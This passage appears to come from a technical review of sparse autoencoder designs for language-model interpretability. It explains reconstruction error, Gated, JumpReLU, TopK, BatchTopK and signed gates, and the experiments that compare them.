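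When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The unpredictable part therefore affects the model's output. But adding back any part of the error moves the reconstruction closer to the original activation, so the lower loss does not show that the part contains features. It could also consist of distortions that the autoencoder introduced.

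Attempts to reduce the unpredictable part of the reconstruction error had limited success. A stronger method for finding codes lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left this part almost unchanged. Reconstructions of the activations that feed into the layer predicted 4 to 14 per cent of this part, so autoencoders elsewhere in the model capture some of what one autoencoder misses.

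### When the reconstruction replaces the activation

Reconstruction accuracy matters in its own right when researchers want to explain a behaviour entirely in terms of latents, because they then have to run the model on the latents' contributions alone, without the error term to supply what the reconstruction misses.

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. They studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They treated every latent at every layer as a possible part of the circuit, and every error term as well. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. They called this faithfulness:

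faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

Circuits of about 100 parts in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 parts to account for half of it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the autoencoders, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. When they removed the error terms of the residual stream, the models' performance on the task collapsed, and adding more latents did not fully restore it. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

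Keeping the error terms makes the decomposition exact but leaves part of it unexplained. Anthropic's later circuit studies, which use related networks called transcoders, also include error terms so that the simplified model matches the original. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a 2025 follow-up to the work by Marks and colleagues, these terms often account for much of the effect on the output, especially for complex or unusual prompts.

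The follow-up repeated the verb experiment on Gemma-2-2B and found that the faithfulness score can take extreme values when the model has no clear preference between the verbs, because the denominator is then close to zero. The follow-up therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the correct verb. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 parts fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

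*What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that removing the error terms of the residual stream destroyed performance, as in the original study, but that restoring a small group of latents in the later middle layers to their normal values repaired the damage completely. The error terms seem to matter because later layers need them to compute those latents. The researchers suggested that the model computes some features gradually over several layers, and that the error terms contain unfinished versions of these features that no latent represents yet.

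The error terms seem to carry information about the particular sentence. When the researchers inserted error terms from a prompt that called for the other form of the verb into the original run, the model shifted towards that form. This result is hard to reconcile with a commenter's simpler explanation of the damage, which is that later layers malfunction because a reconstruction without its error term is an unfamiliar input. Unfamiliar inputs could still account for some of the damage. The researchers describe their results as preliminary and have not tested whether the effect comes from the linearly predictable part of the error or from the rest.

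## Gates with a learned threshold: Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

Part of the reconstruction error in the autoencoders of 2023 comes from the L1 penalty, which makes latent values too low. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published two designs that avoid this, the Gated autoencoder in April and the JumpReLU autoencoder in July. Both learn a threshold for each latent that determines whether it is on but doesn't lower its value.

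### How the L1 penalty lowers latent values

In the 2023 autoencoders, the loss for a single active latent with correct value a is lowest when the latent's value is a − λ/2, where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty. With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at 0.8, where the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total of 0.36. At the correct value, 1, the reconstruction error is zero but the penalty is 0.4. Shrinking the value doesn't make the code sparser, because the latent is active at both values.

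The penalty reduces every active latent by the same amount, so weak ones lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 0.4, a correct value of 2 becomes 1.8, and a correct value of 0.4 becomes 0.2. Multiplying every latent by the same factor cannot correct this. A factor of 1.25 restores 0.8 to 1, but it turns 1.8 into 2.25 instead of 2, and 0.2 into 0.25 instead of 0.4.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* measures shrinkage with a number γ, the average squared length of the reconstructions divided by the average dot product of reconstruction and activation. Dividing all reconstructions by γ brings them as close to the activations as a single scale factor can. An autoencoder that always returned 80 per cent of the activation would have γ = 0.8. Comparing lengths alone would be misleading, because a reconstruction that lacks a feature is also too short. If the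 activation is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (1, 0), which is shorter than the activation but has γ = 1.

In the residual stream of layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ was 0.77 for an L1-trained autoencoder with an L0 of about 10, and 0.88 for one with an L0 of about 28. A heavier L1 penalty makes codes sparser and shrinks their values more. Five runs at the same layer, in which most latents had died, did not follow this pattern. Their γ ranged from 0.95 to 2.18, so failed training can hide shrinkage.

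### Why a lower bias has the same fault

A ReLU gate would distort latent values even without an L1 penalty, because the negative encoder bias that stops interference from switching a latent on also lowers the latent's value whenever its feature is present.

A toy case from the Gated paper shows that rescaling doesn't solve this either. In it, the reading along a latent's encoder direction averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU that starts at 0 passes on correct values, but it also turns on for half of the inputs without the feature. Starting at 1 cuts this share to 16 per cent, but it also subtracts 1 from every reading that gets through, so a reading of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output corrects the average, but a reading of 1.5 then comes out as 1 and a reading of 2.5 as 3.

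The problem is that one number sets both the point where the latent turns on and the point from which the gate measures its value. JumpReLU separates the two by outputting the pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. The table shows what each rule outputs for four latents.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation before any added bias | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
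| ReLU | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the 0.3 is interference, the plain ReLU leaves on a latent that should be off. The bias of −0.5 and the threshold of 0.5 both turn that latent off and leave the other two on. But the bias changes the ratio between their values from 2:1 to 7:1, which would mislead anyone who reads the code as a measure of how strongly each feature is present.

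### The Gated autoencoder

The Gated autoencoder computes two things for each latent. A gating path decides whether the latent is on, and a magnitude path sets its value:

g = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

v = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

zᵢ = vᵢ if gᵢ > 0, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

Separate encoder matrices for the gate and magnitude paths would make the autoencoder 50 per cent larger, so the two paths share their directions. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number. This design adds only two parameters per latent to the standard autoencoder.

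When the two paths share directions, they are equivalent to one encoder followed by a JumpReLU gate. A latent with factor ρ has a threshold of b_mag − ρb_gate. In the table's example, ρ = 1, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0, so the threshold is 0.5. The gating path is positive only for the first two latents, and the magnitude path passes on their full values, 1.2 and 0.6.

Training the gating path takes some care. Its output is a yes or a no, and a small change in its bias usually changes nothing, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal from the reconstruction. The training loss therefore uses the numbers g directly:

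‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_aux‖²

The middle term is an L1 penalty on the positive entries of g. In the last term, x̂_aux is the decoder's output when its code is ReLU(g). This auxiliary term trains the gating path to turn on latents that help reconstruct the input. Without it, only the penalty would affect b_gate, which would keep falling until the latents turned off.

The L1 penalty still shrinks g. In the single-latent example, the gating path would settle at 0.8 instead of 1. This does no harm because the code uses only the sign of g, and the magnitude path can still return 1 because its output isn't penalized.

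The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken values in g do not influence the dictionary. Letting this term train the decoder as well made results worse. Removing the factor ρ made them slightly worse. Giving the two paths entirely separate directions made the encoder more flexible but did not improve results.

### What the Gated design gained

Running the decoder twice makes each training step up to 50 per cent more expensive. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the standard autoencoders 50 per cent more latents. They tested both designs on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B. The Gated autoencoders had the better tradeoff between L0 and loss recovered at every site in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the residual stream and MLP sites in Gemma-7B. These are three of the runs on layer 20 of Gemma-7B:

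| | Standard | Gated | Gated, sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 196,608 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Average L0 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 12.3 |
| Loss recovered | 97.15% | 98.53% | 97.14% |
| Rise in the model's loss | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| γ | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference in loss recovered looks small because zeroing the residual stream raises the model's loss so much. The rise in loss from using the autoencoder's reconstruction is more informative. At the same L0, this rise was roughly half as large with the Gated autoencoder as with the standard one. The Gated autoencoder also matched the standard one with fewer than half as many active latents.

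Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. Wright and Sharkey had drawn attention to shrinkage earlier in 2024 and proposed correcting it with further training. The Gated paper tests a related repair on the one-layer model, keeping the directions of a trained standard autoencoder fixed and learning only a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated autoencoder remained. The rest of the gain presumably comes from better encoder and decoder directions, which the L1 penalty had also distorted.

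Another test suggests that the improvement in the dictionary itself is modest. The researchers discarded the trained encoders and computed codes with a stronger search method. With these codes, the Gated dictionaries did better at most levels of sparsity, but the best standard dictionary was about as good as the best Gated one. The researchers also concede that comparisons by L0 disadvantage the standard design. Its codes contain many barely active latents, which count fully towards L0 but add little to the reconstruction. Deleting them after training might close some of the gap.

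Gated autoencoders reconstruct better, but their latents were not clearly more interpretable. Five people rated the interpretability of 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which design each came from. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This rules out a large loss of interpretability but is weak evidence of a gain.

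Anthropic repeated the comparison in June 2024 and confirmed that the Gated design reconstructs better than the standard one at equal L0. In a blind rating of 100 latents, it found no discernible difference in quality between designs. The designs differed in how many latents were frequently active. At an L0 of 37, the Gated autoencoder had 4,998 latents that were active on more than 0.1 per cent of tokens, while a standard autoencoder with an L0 of 38 had 360.

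A gate that makes values jump also conflicts with Bricken and colleagues' argument that the encoder should resemble an MLP layer, since language models contain no such jumps. The Gated paper reports no sign of overfitting on unseen text but does not test whether the model uses the latents' directions. The jump also complicates the use of integrated gradients, a method that estimates a latent's importance by following a gradual change in the activations.

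### JumpReLU and a penalty on the count

The Gated autoencoder still needs an L1 penalty and an auxiliary loss. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, removed both. Their autoencoder has a single encoder, a JumpReLU gate with its own threshold for each latent, and the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the code's L0. Every active latent costs λ, whatever its value. For the single latent with correct value a, turning it on at that value costs λ, and leaving it off costs a². The best choice is therefore to turn it on only if a is larger than √λ, and then to give it exactly the value a. With λ = 0.4 the cut-off is about 0.63. A latent with a = 1 stays at 1, where the L1 penalty would have lowered it to 0.8, and a latent with a = 0.6 turns off.

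Rescaling a latent does not change the number of active latents, so the decoder directions no longer need a fixed length. The main experiments still used directions of length 1, but removing this constraint later turned out not to change the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy.

### Training a threshold through a step

Earlier researchers used the L1 penalty because a count of active latents provides no gradient. If a latent's threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the code for an input changes only if the latent's pre-activation lies between those two numbers. For almost every input, then, the slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero.

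Averaged over all inputs, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a small move of the threshold always affects a few of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of this average. Write uᵢ for the pre-activation of latent i, r for the remaining error x − x̂, and pᵢ(θᵢ) for the density of inputs whose pre-activation lies at the threshold. Then the slope is

(E[2θᵢ dᵢ · r | uᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

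where E[… | uᵢ = θᵢ] is the average over inputs that lie exactly at the threshold. That average is the squared error that raising the threshold would add by turning the latent off for those inputs, and λ is the penalty that it would save. The density scales the result by how many inputs are affected.

No input in a finite batch lies exactly at the threshold, so training uses those within a narrow window of width ε around it. With N inputs in the batch, the estimate of the slope is

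(1/(Nε)) × Σ (2θᵢ dᵢ · r − λ), summed over inputs inside the window

Suppose θ = 0.5, λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the pre-activation always equals the correct value, and the other latents leave no error along this direction. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, ten have pre-activations just below the threshold and ten just above. Below it, the latent is off and leaves an error of about 0.5, so 2θd · r is about 0.5. Above it, the latent is on and leaves no error, so the term is 0. The average is 0.25, which is less than the penalty of 0.4, and the estimated slope is 20/(1,000 × 0.1) × (0.25 − 0.4) = −0.03. Gradient descent therefore raises the threshold until it reaches the cut-off from the single-latent calculation, √0.4 or about 0.63, where the added error equals the saved penalty.

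The implementation computes this estimate by replacing the derivative of the step with a narrow bump during the backward pass, while the forward pass keeps the true step. This is called a straight-through estimator. Only the thresholds receive the substitute gradient. The count gives the encoder weights no gradient, so they train only to reconstruct the input, and training controls sparsity only through the thresholds.

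The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased by inputs far from the threshold if the window is too wide. A width of 0.001 worked across models and layers once the activations were scaled to a mean squared length of 1. The shape of the bump made little difference.

The same technique can train for a chosen L0. Instead of λ‖z‖₀, the loss then contains

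λ(‖z‖₀/L0_target − 1)²

With a target of 50 active latents, codes with 40 and 60 both incur a penalty of 0.04λ. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders trained this way ended close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as the others. With the simpler penalty, a researcher has to try several values of λ to find out what L0 each produces.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gates by training autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens, for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, replacing activations with JumpReLU reconstructions consistently raised the model's loss less than replacing them with Gated ones. The JumpReLU autoencoders also equalled or slightly beat autoencoders with a TopK gate, which keeps a fixed number of latents. The researchers called their design a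 "mild improvement" on existing methods. It also takes less compute to train, since it needs neither a second pass through the decoder nor a search for the largest entries.

Few JumpReLU latents died, even without resampling, whereas about 40 per cent of the latents at layer 20 were dead with the original Gated loss despite resampling. Anthropic had weighted the L1 penalty in standard autoencoders by the length of the decoder directions. Applying this weighting to the Gated design made resampling unnecessary but left the tradeoff between L0 and accuracy about the same.

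Five people judged whether each of 405 latents had a single clear meaning. The latents came from 81 autoencoders with average L0 values near 20, 75 and 150, and the three designs received similar ratings. In an automated test on 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote a description of each latent and predicted the latent's values from it. Gated latents had slightly lower average scores than JumpReLU latents, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. The model predicted values on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so the test does not show how well the descriptions apply to new text. Latents from an untrained JumpReLU autoencoder scored much worse, though clearly above zero.

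JumpReLU autoencoders have more latents that are active on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated ones do, and people find these latents harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, but a much larger share of a typical code. Seventy of them would account for at least 7 of the latents active on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought that a different penalty could suppress them, but warned that this might reduce JumpReLU's accuracy towards that of the Gated design. If so, JumpReLU's advantage in accuracy comes partly from these latents.

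The published comparison covers only one language model, although preliminary experiments on Pythia gave similar results. It shows that JumpReLU reconstructs better without making latents less interpretable, but it does not show that its latents are more useful for finding circuits or steering a model.

### Anthropic's recipe of January 2025

By January 2025, Anthropic had adopted the JumpReLU gate but not the penalty on the count. Its loss uses

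λ Σ tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

where zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1. A contribution of length 0.1 costs 0.38λ, one of length 1 costs 0.999λ, and one of length 2 costs practically the same. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active latents and barely shrinks large values, but unlike a count it has a slope that can train the encoder directly.

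Anthropic had tried a tanh penalty a year earlier. It improved reconstructions, but Anthropic abandoned it because the latents were harder to interpret. Anthropic was less worried after the June 2024 comparison. Gates that reduce shrinkage also produced latents that activated very often, but these seemed interpretable as long as L0 was low and the dictionary was large.

The recipe also applies the substitute gradient to all the parameters, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply it only to the thresholds. Its window is much wider, with ε = 2 for activations scaled to an average length of √d. On this scale, their setting of 0.001 would correspond to about 0.064 for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

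Anthropic takes several steps to prevent dead latents. It chooses the initial encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input, and raises λ from zero over all of training, rather than over the first 5 per cent as in the April 2024 recipe. A further term applies a very small penalty to latents that are off, which gives them a gradient even when they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Anthropic found this term extremely helpful against dead latents. It had not tested most of the other choices separately, so it is unclear which parts of the recipe are necessary.

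### Gates in released collections

Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for its public collections of autoencoders. The first, from July 2024, contains more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with over 30 million latents in total. Google DeepMind (2024) presented the gate as a better way to balance detecting a feature with estimating its strength. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also uses JumpReLU autoencoders and covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

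For the new collection, the team trained towards a chosen L0 with the squared penalty and added another penalty that prevented very frequent latents. The team also used Matryoshka training, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must each reconstruct the input on their own. According to the project page for *Gemma Scope*, this helped the autoencoders detect more useful concepts.

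JumpReLU has not replaced the other gates. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) starts from widely used public releases, including ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 small and TopK autoencoders from OpenAI. The paper argues that all these gates are limited because their designers fixed the shape of the curve from pre-activation to latent value in advance. JumpReLU, for example, passes on every value above its threshold unchanged, even if values in a certain range are systematically too high.

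Yin and colleagues instead use a trainable curve, the ratio of two polynomials, with negative outputs set to zero. All latents share one curve, so it cannot store a separate threshold for each. To convert a JumpReLU autoencoder, they divide each latent's encoder weights and bias by its threshold, then subtract 1 from the bias and multiply the decoder direction by the threshold. Every latent then jumps at the same point, and a steep curve can approximate the jump. The curve adds 20 parameters to the whole autoencoder.

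They then trained the converted autoencoders further while holding L0 at its original level. Reconstruction improved for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders on three language models. Some of this improvement could have come from the extra training alone, but a control with a frozen curve showed that most of it came from the trainable curve in the ReLU autoencoders. Yin and colleagues also proved that the best autoencoder with such a curve is never worse than the best ReLU autoencoder at the same average L0, because the curve can reproduce ReLU exactly. To prove an advantage over JumpReLU, they needed further assumptions, including that part of the remaining error can be predicted from the pre-activation.

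## Gates that fix the number of active latents, and the meaning of non-negative codes

A threshold gate reaches a chosen L0 only if training moves the thresholds to the right values. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published autoencoders that fix the number of active latents in advance. Their gate, TopK, comes from the k-sparse autoencoder of 2013, but they used separate encoder and decoder matrices and trained at a far larger scale.

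### TopK

For each input, TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

With k = 2, the pre-activations (1.2, 0.6, 0.3, −0.4) give the code (1.2, 0.6, 0, 0). As in the 2013 design, the loss needs no L1 penalty. It is the squared reconstruction error plus a small term for dead latents.

To check that TopK avoids shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, and searched for the latent values with the lowest error. In autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's. In TopK autoencoders, the best values were not systematically higher or lower. Using these values closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, so TopK must also improve the dictionary or the choice of active latents.

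A latent outside the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, and without countermeasures up to 90 per cent of latents died. The extra loss term trains dead latents on what the live ones fail to explain. A latent counts as dead once it has not activated for 10 million tokens. For each input, the method picks the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and runs them through the decoder. The result, ê, is their attempt to rebuild the remaining error e = x − x̂. The loss then includes

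(1/32)‖e − ê‖²

Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the live latents reconstruct (2, 0), leaving an error e of (0, 1). A dead latent with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and a pre-activation of 0.5 contributes (0.3, 0.4), which lowers the squared error in this term from 1 to 0.45. Gradient descent raises the latent's value towards 0.8, the best value for that direction, and turns the direction towards (0, 1). The latent is alive again once its pre-activation is large enough to enter the top k.

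### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Of its latents, 7 per cent were dead. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

Gao and colleagues also trained many smaller autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors, where m is the number of latents:

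error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always predicting the average activation gives an error of 1. Doubling the number of latents reduces the first term by about 11 per cent at k = 32 and 14 per cent at k = 128, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active. The second term does not depend on m and is about 0.20 at k = 32, which would mean that 32 active latents never explain more than 80 per cent of the variance. The formula cannot hold for every dictionary size, because an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every input with a single latent. It also fails when k approaches the number of dimensions, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

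Larger dictionaries need more training data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as m to the power of 0.65, where m is the number of latents, so 16 times as many latents need about six times as many tokens. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at k = 32.

At equal L0, TopK reconstructed about as well as the Gated design and better than ReLU with an L1 penalty, by a margin that grew with dictionary size. Anthropic confirmed both results in its June 2024 replication, although it had not implemented the extra loss for dead latents.

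In the replication, many latents were also active very often. With k = 50, 261 latents were active on more than 1 per cent of tokens, compared with 8 in a Gated autoencoder with an L0 of 37 and 13 in a standard one with an L0 of 38. With k = 100, dozens were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Anthropic concluded that researchers should choose a low k, which is practical because TopK reconstructs well with few active latents. In an automated test, latents from a run with k = 20 were as easy to describe as those from a standard autoencoder with a much larger error. The test may favour TopK, because its codes contain fewer weak activations, which are hard to predict from a description.

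### Sharing the active latents across a batch

TopK uses k latents for every token, whether the activation is simple or complicated. Gao and colleagues called this probably suboptimal and said they would prefer to fix only the average number. They also found that an autoencoder adapts to the value of k used in training. Allowing a few more active latents after training lowered the error, but allowing many more raised it substantially. Adding a second reconstruction loss with 4k active latents prevented this increase but made results at k itself slightly worse.

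Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed the average instead. For a batch of B inputs, their gate keeps the Bk largest pre-activations in the whole batch, wherever they occur. In a batch of two inputs with an average k of 2, it keeps the four largest of all the values:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, −0.4 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 |
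| TopK code | 1.2, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK code | 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

BatchTopK gives the first input three active latents and the second input one. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and the positive pre-activations are the correct strengths, TopK leaves a total squared error of 0.10 and BatchTopK leaves 0.05. Both keep four latents active in total, but BatchTopK's error is lower because it keeps the 0.3 in the first input instead of the 0.2 in the second.

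*Priors in Time* (2025) compares TopK and BatchTopK by the sparsity penalty each implies. TopK acts like a penalty whose weight is set separately for each input so that exactly k latents stay active, while BatchTopK acts like a penalty with one weight for the whole batch.

The batch rule has the unwanted side effect of making an input's code depend on the other inputs in the batch. If the second input had the pre-activations (2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8), the four largest values in the batch would be 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1. The first input would then keep one latent instead of three, although its activation vector had not changed. To report which latents are on for a given token, a researcher would also have to specify the rest of the batch.

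After training, BatchTopK autoencoders therefore use a fixed threshold. To set it, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest positive value that survives in each of many batches (0.3 in the batch above) and average these values. The gate is then a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent, so an input's code depends only on that input. The average number of active latents on new text can differ somewhat from k. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure, and Barez and colleagues describe it as the standard way to use these autoencoders.

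Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens and setting k to 16, 32 or 64. On both models, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better than TopK and worsened the model's predictions less. Its codes had anywhere from one active latent to more than 80. Many of the codes with the fewest active latents were for the start-of-text marker, which carries little information.

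BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on both measures for GPT-2 small. For Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error but preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues consider being able to choose L0 directly an advantage over JumpReLU, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already used a squared penalty to train JumpReLU autoencoders towards a chosen L0. The BatchTopK experiments did not test whether people can interpret the latents.

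### What a negative value would mean

All the gates so far return zero or a positive number, whereas classical sparse coding also allows negative entries. With the three directions in a plane, d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃. A non-negative code for this vector needs two nonzero entries, (1, 1, 0), while a signed code needs only one, (0, 0, −1).

The signed code has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty. But if features 1 and 2 produced the vector, the signed code is wrong because it contains neither of them. If the model instead represents the opposite of feature 3, the non-negative code is wrong because it contains two absent features. Reconstruction error does not show which code is right, so a non-negative gate builds in an assumption about the features.

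That assumption is reasonable for properties that are either absent or present to some degree. For example, the latent for Arabic script is zero on English text, and a negative amount of Arabic script has no clear meaning.

Non-negative values also limit cancellation. If two decoder directions are nearly the same, a signed code can subtract one from the other, so a small change in the activation can require large entries of opposite sign. With non-negative values, two such latents can only reinforce each other, but latents with opposing decoder directions can still cancel.

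A third argument for one-sided latents comes from superposition. Two rare features that share one dimension in opposite directions, as in the example by Shi and colleagues, may be unrelated. Two one-sided latents with opposite directions can represent them separately. One signed latent reconstructs the activation just as well, but it is positive for the first feature and negative for the second, so it has two unrelated meanings.

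### The case for signed latents

Some properties seem to have two sides, such as positive and negative sentiment. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that non-negative autoencoders split such properties into two latents or lose one side. Their AbsTopK gate keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. With k = 3, TopK turns (1.2, 0.6, 0.3, −0.4) into (1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0), while AbsTopK returns (1.2, 0.6, 0, −0.4).

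They arrive at this gate by treating an encoder as one step of an iterative sparse coding algorithm such as ISTA. In that step, the gate finds the code closest to the pre-activations, subject to a penalty or limit on its entries. Each sparsity rule then has a non-negative and a signed version:

| Sparsity rule | Non-negative codes | Signed codes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | ReLU with a lower bias | Soft thresholding, as in ISTA |
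| Penalty on the number of active latents | JumpReLU | A threshold on the absolute value |
| At most k active latents | TopK | AbsTopK |

Zhu and colleagues trained autoencoders on four language models with up to 4 billion parameters. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity. In pairs of sentences that differed only in having "man" or "woman", one AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

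They also used the latents to steer two of the models towards refusing harmful requests. On one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered a general knowledge score from 77.3 to 75.9. TopK did slightly worse, with scores of 78.2 and 75.2.

The comparison of reconstruction errors favours AbsTopK in one respect, because a signed latent can add or subtract its decoder direction, which gives a signed dictionary twice as many directions as a non-negative one of the same size. The JumpReLU results are also a weak comparison, because the researchers varied L0 by adjusting the threshold by hand instead of learning it during training.

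*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives another argument for signed codes. Trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, which use up capacity and violate the low-coherence condition under which classical theory guarantees a unique sparse code. But that theory allows codes with negative entries. In a non-negative code, a direction d and its opposite −d are easy to tell apart, because a positive multiple of one never equals a positive multiple of the other. Opposite pairs are therefore a weaker objection to non-negative autoencoders than the classical condition suggests.

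### Do the two signs have opposite meanings?

A fairer test gives the non-negative autoencoder twice as many latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) compared a signed Gated autoencoder with 16,384 latents to an ordinary one with 32,768. The signed gate outputs zero when the pre-activation is between a negative and a positive threshold, and a positive or negative value otherwise. If a fraction p of all features came in exactly opposite pairs, the signed design would need 1 − p/2 times as many latents as the ordinary one.

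They tested both designs at three places in each of two language models. At an L0 of 64, the smaller signed autoencoder explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than the other design. Its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

At one site, more than 80 per cent of the larger Gated autoencoder's 32,768 latents were dead, so the signed autoencoder was matching an autoencoder with fewer than 6,600 working latents. When both designs had 16,384 latents, the signed one explained more variance for MLP outputs but slightly less for attention outputs.

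Wieciech and colleagues also checked whether the two sides of a signed latent mean opposite things. Judges who did not know which design a latent came from could rarely name an opposition between its positive and negative sides, or between nearly opposite latents in the ordinary Gated autoencoder. The researchers conclude that signed latents mainly save capacity. One would expect this result if models often store unrelated features in opposite directions, but it could also mean that training pairs them for convenience.

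The results were more favourable for intervention, where raising and lowering one signed latent moved the model's behaviour in opposite directions. A pair of supposedly opposite non-negative latents did not work as a two-way control. So a signed latent can be useful for steering even when nobody can name what its two sides have in common.

### Each gate assumes a geometry

As well as constraining the sign of the code, a gate limits the shape of the region in which a latent can be active, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions*. They studied how well these regions match concepts, meaning groups of activation vectors that share a property. A concept can occupy several dimensions, unlike a feature with a single direction.

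With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept only if such a boundary can separate that concept from everything else. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Any flat boundary that puts the middle one on the active side also puts at least one of the others there, so no latent can be active for the middle concept alone.

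With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the pre-activations of all the others, so the region where it is active can have a more complicated shape. But if the encoder has no bias, multiplying the centred activation by any positive number scales every pre-activation equally and keeps their order, so the gate selects the same latents. Using TopK therefore means assuming that concepts differ in angle and, because k is fixed, that they all need the same number of latents.

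Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data. In the first experiment, they placed clusters of points in a plane at different distances from the origin. They used the F1 score to measure how well single latents identified a cluster. The score is 1 when a latent is active on every point in the cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most about 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both.

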